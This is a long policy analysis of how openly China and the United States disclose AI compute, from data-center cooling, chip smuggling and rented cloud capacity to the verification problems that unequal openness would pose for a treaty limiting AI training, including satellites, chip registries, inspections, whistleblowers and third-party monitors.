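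American permits also help researchers estimate the cooling capacity of Chinese buildings. Epoch AI's model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, based on its seven cooling towers with two large fans each. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Checks like this gave the researchers some confidence in using the model where they have no permits. But the model once produced a far too high estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. They noticed because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not notice a smaller mistake at a Chinese site.

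Horinger is small by American standards, even with generous assumptions. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, call it one of China's largest AI data centers but estimate that it has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. Errors of the usual size can't explain so large a difference.

### The Chinese record

Chinese authorities publish more about data centers than the Soviet Union did about missile factories. Local governments post investment approvals and tenders. In July 2025, Bloomberg used such documents to find plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centers in China's western deserts, although the plans do not show that the buyers obtained the chips. In September 2026, a local government announced that another data center building in Horinger had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch AI used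 the notice to estimate when the building would open.

Officials also like to advertise new projects. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) celebrated the opening of a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Such figures often describe ambitions, and projects already operating in Inner Mongolia accounted for only 7.46 percent of planned investment, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). Other plans become public through leaks. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from unnamed sources that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in the region. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the chips would provide roughly 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has now.

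The Chinese government also publishes national totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. One exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, and an H100 performs about 10^15 at this precision, so the total is roughly 800,000 H100e. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. The research firm IDC had projected only 1,037. China may have built faster than IDC expected, or officials may have changed what they counted.

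ChinaTalk tried to count the chips directly and added those that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
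| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. If the government's 1,590 exaflops also refers to 16-bit operations, it corresponds to 1.6 million, which is close to that total. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently and estimating from the computing needs of Chinese models, also reached about 2.8 million. Still, ChinaTalk says it is confident only of the order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, as summarized in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

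Researchers can count legal purchases most accurately because American companies report their sales. Stock market rules also make some Chinese chip companies disclose their shipments. Iluvatar, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had shipped about 53,000 chips by June 2025. The AI developer Zhipu listed there the same month. Its prospectus showed that it spent about 1.55 billion yuan on computing services in 2024, roughly 70 percent of its research budget. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publishing audited accounts at the time.

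Huawei, China's largest producer of AI chips, has no outside shareholders and does not publish its chip output. American officials estimated in 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 1.25 million Huawei chips since the beginning of 2024. Part of the difference comes from chips that Huawei did not make. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for a Chinese company secretly acting for Huawei. RAND valued them at about a million H100 equivalents, more than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's table.

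Forecasts of Huawei's output depend on what analysts expect to limit it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would soon have enough capacity that it no longer limited Huawei. Epoch AI expects the supply of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei, and estimates that the company will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress calculated that an American rule could allow China to buy up to a million Nvidia H200 chips, about four times what it could make itself that year. An H200 counts as about one H100 equivalent, so this implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100 equivalents.

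The national total is therefore better established than the chips' locations. Horinger and the other Inner Mongolian site together have about 204,000 H100e, only 11 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which describes the second site, lists TikTok's owner, ByteDance, only as a "speculative" owner and user.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers avoid leaving records, but prosecutors and journalists have uncovered many of their shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100e in public allegations through 2025. If those allegations were all correct and covered 80 percent of smuggling, the true total would be 375,000. If they covered only 10 percent, it would be 3 million. Epoch AI also estimated sales on the Chinese black market and discounted allegations that might be false. Its combined estimate is 660,000,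 with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Substituting this estimate for ChinaTalk's figure would raise the Chinese total to about 3 million.

One indictment can change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

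Some of the best evidence that restricted American chips are smuggled into China comes from China itself. Selling the chips is legal there, so dealers advertise them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data unreliable. China also had no reason to hide imports that broke only American law. Its customs agency recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

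Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. Chinese companies can generally use restricted chips legally as long as the chips stay outside China, and many of the chips they rent are in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead rules out the chips that cloud companies could not be renting to China. After it excludes those reserved for leading American laboratories, about 11 million H100e remain unaccounted for, more than twice the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute use.

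Beijing could not easily keep this information from Washington, because Congress could require American cloud companies to identify their customers. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024. In 2026, ChinaTalk still wanted the government to adopt one. It did not know whether Washington had a better secret estimate, but hoped so.

### What China has closed off

China has restricted several sources that foreign researchers used to rely on. The TOP500, an international ranking of supercomputers, depends on owners to submit their results. China had more than 220 of the 500 machines on the list in November 2019 but fewer than 50 by June 2025, although it had kept building supercomputers. By 2021 it had at least two machines capable of more than 10^18 operations a second, but it submitted neither. Outsiders learned about one of them partly from a Chinese scientific paper that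 won a major computing prize that year.

The United States put several Chinese supercomputing organizations on its export blacklist in 2019 and 2021, which made publicity risky for them. American companies also leave most of their largest AI clusters out of the supercomputer ranking, but outsiders can find many of these through permits and satellite images.

In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some foreign customers corporate registration records. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that May that American studies based on Chinese public sources, including CSET's, had alarmed officials in Beijing and led to some of the restrictions. In 2021 CSET researchers had used 343 published contracts to study the AI equipment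 that the Chinese military was buying, and by explaining their sources they also showed Beijing what to restrict.

These restrictions do little to hide large buildings, but they make it harder to learn who owns a site, who uses it and where the chips came from. They also make foreign researchers rely more on stock exchange filings, which Chinese companies must publish to raise money from foreign investors.

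### Open models and closed laboratories

Chinese companies have often been more open than American ones about the models themselves. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, along with its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to the report, V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters to process each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so outsiders could calculate the total as 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That total is plausible, because to reach it in the 2.8 million hours of chip time DeepSeek reported, the chips would have had to run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is a normal rate.

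DeepSeek's report covered only the final training run. It left out the cost of earlier experiments, and the company did not disclose how many chips it owned. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in unusual detail.

OpenAI omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Leading American laboratories have mostly continued to withhold such details and the weights of their best models. There are exceptions in both countries. OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, and Alibaba kept those of its flagship Qwen3-Max private the following month.

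American laboratories publish little about training, so outsiders infer it from the companies' spending, chips and model performance. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that public estimates of the compute used to train its Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan could know this from Anthropic's records, but he gave no figures that would let outsiders correct each estimate. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which outsiders cannot see in satellite images.

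Companies have a good commercial reason to keep these secrets from competitors. The American government can demand them through legislation, a subpoena or a condition in a contract, and employees and investors can sue. The Chinese state can obtain company records at least as easily, but foreigners have few ways to force it to share them. DeepSeek's openness also depends on Beijing's continued permission. Outsiders can learn more about where American companies compute than about what they compute, while for Chinese laboratories they can often learn more about what is computed than where.

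### Facilities, training runs and capabilities

In both countries, outsiders can find most very large data centers because their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Small data centers are hard to find in either country. American permits reveal some projects before construction starts. Outsiders can often estimate the compute of a well-documented American site to within a few tens of percent. For a large Chinese site, an error of a factor of two is quite possible, since mistakes about the cooling, the chips and the occupancy can compound. Governments have better satellites and can intercept communications, so they probably know more about Chinese sites than these public estimates show.

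Seeing a data center reveals little about the training done inside it. If all the chips at Abilene ran at a third of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. Horinger would need about three weeks, provided Huawei's chips worked together equally well. A satellite might confirm that the fans were turning during those weeks, but the site would look much the same if its operator were using it to answer users' questions. Foreign researchers know more about DeepSeek's V3 training run than about most recent American ones only because DeepSeek described it.

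Anyone with enough hardware can download a Chinese model's weights, test the model for as long as they like, and retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. With most leading American models, outsiders can usually test only the version the company offers, on its terms. Chinese laboratories can pay for that access like other customers and read American research, so they can judge the abilities of released American models fairly well. For unreleased models in either country, outsiders have to rely on leaks or the developer's own account.

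## Verifying an AI agreement between unequally open states

No treaty limits AI development, but several groups have drafted treaties detailed enough to show where unequal openness would matter. The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This research group expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

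The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require any cluster with computing power greater than that of 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility, and outlaw research that would make training much more efficient. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body of inspectors would work under the council.

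### Who would gain from the imbalance

An American company that broke such a treaty would have to hide the violation from its employees, local reporters, permit offices and courts. A Chinese state project would mainly have to hide from foreign intelligence. Critics conclude that, in practice, a treaty would bind only the United States.

In May 2025, Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a military command complex near the capital could also hide a huge AI data center. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which would lose business if AI development stopped. He argued in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that if democracies stopped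 developing AI, authoritarian countries would continue, because nothing could enforce an agreement.

Webster acknowledges there is no public evidence of such a data center, but adds that a covert program would hide the evidence. That is true, but the same argument, which American analysts made about Iraq in 2002, could be repeated after any number of clean inspections.

A stronger version of the argument concerns institutions. *A Narrow Path*, another treaty proposal, relies on national regulators independent of political decisions. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses examples from Chinese technology, finance and energy regulation to argue that such mechanisms can fail in China. The superintelligence draft also relies on domestic agencies to punish forbidden research, and a Chinese agency could hardly punish a project that the party leadership had ordered.

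AI training needs chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. Most advanced chips also depend on a few suppliers outside China. The United States could cheat too. Its laboratories publish little about training, its military and intelligence agencies have their own data centers, and it once hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

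From China's point of view, verification is biased toward the United States, which has better satellites and spies. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. It had also pressed for a high threshold for approving inspections, and the treaty requires 30 of 51 votes.

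### Satellites and other intelligence

Satellites can find undeclared data centers even in a country with no free press. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 10,000 H100e can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Smaller clusters can use ordinary air conditioning.

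The table combines their estimates with the draft treaty's timetable. The training times are for chips running at peak speed, so a real run would take about three times as long.

| Cluster (H100e) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
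| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |

The limit of about 10 megawatts rests largely on one image classifier, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed the only four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice if deliberately concealed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

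China's less efficient chips partly offset its secrecy. At the compute per megawatt that Epoch AI estimated for Horinger and Abilene, a 10-megawatt site would hold Huawei chips equivalent to about 4,800 H100s, or Nvidia chips equivalent to about 12,400. If satellites miss everything below 10 megawatts, the United States could hide more than twice as much compute at one site as China could. This difference disappears if China uses smuggled Nvidia chips, and it will shrink as Huawei's chips improve.

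Agents, intercepted messages and hacking can reveal what satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against letting an international agency spy, since that would expose governments to new intelligence risks. The superintelligence draft leaves spying to governments. It borrows the 1972 promise not to interfere with national technical means, which was made to protect satellites, but its definition of the term includes "cyber" capabilities. Applied to hacking, the promise might forbid a company to shut out an intruder who claimed to be verifying the treaty. An intruder could also steal the company's models, so the country with the better models would have more to lose.

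### Chip registries and declarations

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends focusing on chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites, so a violation may not need a large building. Each government would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and then make sure the chips stayed where they were.

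The method can work without journalists or informants if the sales records are reliable. One company in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. The records for Huawei's chips would come from companies that the Chinese state can pressure, so inspectors would have to count the output at the factory, as Americans once did at Votkinsk.

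Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. They expect that further work would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about that many.

New chips could report their own location. A server would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers could narrow the location to a region without revealing an address. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret signing key and uses it elsewhere.

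Chinese officials have already treated location tracking in chips as a threat. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed it for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. A tracking system designed by only one country would probably meet the same suspicion.

China would reveal more than the United States by declaring its chips, because many large American sites are already public. The chips' locations would be sensitive because the superintelligence draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on violators' data centers as a last resort. The registry could also serve as a list of targets, as photographs taken under the 1955 Open Skies proposal might have.

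A truthful Chinese declaration would also include smuggled chips, and American prosecutors could use their serial numbers to trace the smugglers. China would then have a reason to underreport even if it were doing no forbidden training, and inspectors who found the undeclared chips might take them as proof of a secret project. An amnesty for declared chips would remove this motive without weakening the treaty much, though American officials who had spent years enforcing export controls would dislike it.

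### Inspections and equal quotas

Inspectors at a declared data center would count chips, install cameras and seals, and make sure nothing left the site without being recorded. None of this requires a free press. But the draft calls for inspectors to stay at the site at least until technical methods improve, which would give them time to learn about suppliers, security and customers.

The American companies would probably have more valuable commercial secrets to lose. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data center. American inspectors in China would learn how well Huawei's chips worked and where operators had obtained foreign ones, which would help Washington tighten its export controls. Both countries' most sensitive sites would be those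 that military and intelligence agencies use. The draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at these sites, although a government could most easily hide a project there.

Undeclared sites would require challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a suspicious building. Under the draft, the host has to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may check people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection unanimously, and its two original members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A veto would arouse suspicion without revealing what was in the building.

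The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. As under the INF Treaty, equal quotas could produce unequal chances of detection. Suppose public permits and news reports explain most large buildings in the open country, leaving 40 suspicious ones, while 200 remain in the closed country. If each country has one hidden site among its suspicious buildings, 20 random visits have a 50 percent chance of finding it in the open country and a 10 percent chance in the closed one. Inspectors would need 100 visits in the closed country to have the same 50 percent chance there.

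Negotiators could tie each country's quota of visits to the number of large buildings or power connections it had not explained. China could then reduce the number of visits it had to accept by publishing permits and electricity data. It might still reject unequal quotas as discriminatory. The United States would have to accept more visits if its companies became more secretive.

### Checking chips without seeing the models

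Inspectors need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one for users, without seeing the model. One of the simpler methods is to limit the data connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the data center.

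A slow connection between groups of chips can carry text but not the updates that chips exchange during training. A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 400 kilobytes a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters might require each group to share 200 gigabytes of updates after every step. At 400 kilobytes a second, each exchange would take almost six days, and training takes many thousands of steps. An inspector could check the cables and traffic limits without learning anything about the model. Limiting the connection will become less reliable as researchers find ways to train with less communication.

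Another approach is to account for all the work the chips do. The operator keeps a log, inspectors check it by rerunning a sample of the tasks, and the operator shows that too little unexplained computing time remains for a forbidden run. The low limit in the superintelligence draft makes this very demanding. At full speed, 100,000 H100e can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Even if inspectors account for 99 percent of that, the rest is enough for 30 forbidden runs.

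A more elaborate proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared task and control which other chips it connects to. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but they expected most verification methods to need years more research.

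These methods reduce what inspectors can learn in both countries, much as the limited scans did at Votkinsk. They would help an open state and a closed state equally, provided both trusted the equipment. Building that trust would probably require the two sides to design the devices jointly and let each other take samples apart. Remote shutdown, which the draft also allows, would be harder to accept, because a fault or a stolen key could let a rival disable a country's chips. The devices also cannot check chips that inspectors do not know about.

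### Interviews with researchers

The technical methods will catch less over time if researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a violation that needed 10,000 H100e would need about 1,100 after two years and 370 after three, far too few for satellites to find. The draft therefore restricts the research itself. Verifying such restrictions depends much more on what people are willing to say, which is where open and closed societies differ most.

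*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges secret AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because it needs few chips and no other conspicuous physical inputs. Under the superintelligence draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and station auditors in high-risk organizations.

The number of researchers is manageable. The drafters counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models and estimated that the top companies employed about 5,000 researchers in all. The three Chinese developers in the count had published their contributors' names, while Anthropic and xAI had not given enough detail to be included. In this respect, some Chinese laboratories are easier to monitor than some American ones. The lists would also help intelligence services choose whom to recruit.

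Inspectors may interview someone who knows about a secret project and still not get an honest answer. If 50 of 5,000 researchers know about the project and inspectors interview 200 at random, they have an 87 percent chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If half of those who know would admit it, the chance of discovery is about 63 percent. If only one in 20 would, it is less than 10 percent. The draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect an American from improper questions but might frighten a Chinese researcher into silence. Interviewers from both countries could also pick up technical ideas, and China would probably gain more if American laboratories were still ahead.

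The 2026 proposal on research restrictions also suggests better lie detectors and sting operations. A government could run a sting against its own citizens, but a foreign government that tried it would be spying. Lie detectors still have the weaknesses that undermined similar proposals in the 1950s.

### Whistleblowers and the law

The superintelligence draft rates whistleblowers as less reliable for finding chips at home but very useful for checking on another country, because even a carefully divided state project involves many people, some of whom may fear superintelligence themselves. But reporting can also be most dangerous in a foreign state project. The draft would cancel secrecy contracts that prevent reporting, make retaliation a treaty violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families.

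Existing laws protect much less. The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to violations of the Act from August 2026. In the United States, a California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks at large AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed national protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025. China's constitution gives citizens the right to complain to the authorities about officials, and regulators reward some reports of corporate wrongdoing, but the authorities decide which complaints are welcome. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19.

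| | Where an insider can report with some legal protection | What the law leaves out or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Employer, public authorities, and in some cases the press | The AI Act does not cover military and national security systems |
| United States | Company channels and public authorities; for secret programs, inspectors general and congressional committees | Giving defense secrets to a foreign government is a serious crime |
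| China | Official channels, with little independent protection | Giving state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty |

None of these laws clearly protects someone who tells an international inspector about a secret government project. The American and European laws would help most with violations by private companies, and a free press gives insiders there another outlet. Every party would have to change its law to fulfill the treaty's promise, and an independent court could then enforce the change in the United States but probably not in China.

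The draft's rules on informants also conflict. The technical body must guard their identities, but it may not filter or withhold any information from the United States and China. A Chinese engineer's report would therefore reach Beijing, and even with the name removed, details that only a few people knew could identify the engineer. Negotiators could fix this by letting a small independent office receive reports and pass on only the location to inspect. The accused government would then have to accept an inspection without seeing the evidence, which would make false reports harder to rebut.

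Asylum would help those who could leave. In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports, and workers on a secret military project would be even easier to keep at home. Asylum is therefore most useful for people already abroad, such as conference visitors, and for defectors a foreign intelligence service can get out. The drafters considered paying informants but worried that it would look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

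### Third-party monitors

A third party could inspect sensitive material and tell each government only whether the other had complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar for nuclear material, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. For AI, officials from a neutral country might run a data center where inspectors could repeat part of a company's work. Both countries would have to trust that nothing would leak from it, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

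China and the United States used a third party in a smaller dispute in 1993. The United States alleged that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched its containers at Dammam with American experts present and found none. The search settled the facts and showed that a third party can clear a wrongly accused country. But the United States refused to apologize, and many Chinese officials remembered the case as bullying based on bad intelligence.

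An AI inspectorate would have trouble finding qualified people with no ties to either country, since both employ so many of the leading specialists. It would also need leads, for which the IAEA has relied on satellite images and documents from member governments, so a third party would inherit some of the imbalance in those governments' intelligence. The United Nations teams in Iraq gave closed states a lasting reason to fear that international inspectors might work for the CIA. Neutral monitors could reduce what each rival learned from the other, but the monitors' home countries would gain valuable knowledge.

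Under the superintelligence draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using everything the inspectors had collected. The draft's technical body could not replace national judgments.

### How soon an undeclared project would come to light

The deadlines in the superintelligence draft are goals for registering chips, not forecasts of how quickly anyone would discover a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site can escape notice, but not how long it would take to discover one. Discovery time matters because 10,000 H100e could complete a forbidden run in days. After one country raises a concern, the draft gives the other up to five days to explain. If the council then approves an inspection, that country has up to 24 hours to open the site.

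Suppose outsiders have a 15 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project in an open state and a 5 percent chance in a closed one. Over a 12-day training run, the chances are about 6 and 2 percent, so both projects would probably go undiscovered. Over a year, they are 86 and 46 percent. Unequal openness would matter much more for a long project than for a single run.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how an agreement could work even if it missed some violations. It recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, report that about 99 percent of relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center.

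The scenario considers a secret project with about 500,000 H100e in a world that has 200 million. About half of the world's total would go to AI research, giving the declared projects roughly 200 times as much research compute as the secret one. The scenario estimates a less than 10 percent chance that such a project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. By the superintelligence draft's standard, however, a secret project of this size would be a disastrous failure, since 500,000 H100e could perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour.

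The two plans differ on which violations matter, as the Carter administration and its critics did over SALT II. If any run above a low limit could be catastrophic, no current verification method is good enough in either country. If the danger is that a cheater might overtake everyone else, verification can miss small projects and still succeed. A country might also cheat without expecting to win, because the agreement was slowing its rival. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

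### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

Official talks are far from any of these measures. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) described the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks.

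Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites the White House as saying that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump was reluctant to accept new limits because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

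Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Satellite images and data center inspections could not show whether a person had really made the decision to begin an operation, so each country would have to rely on the other's word or on a leak.

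Three days before the meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they give China another reason not to disclose where it gets its compute.

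The incident channel and the statement on military decisions resemble the first steps in Scher and colleagues' proposed plan for reaching a treaty. In the plan's next stage, both governments would confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of important data centers each year and give notice of major training runs. The agreements announced so far include neither measure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
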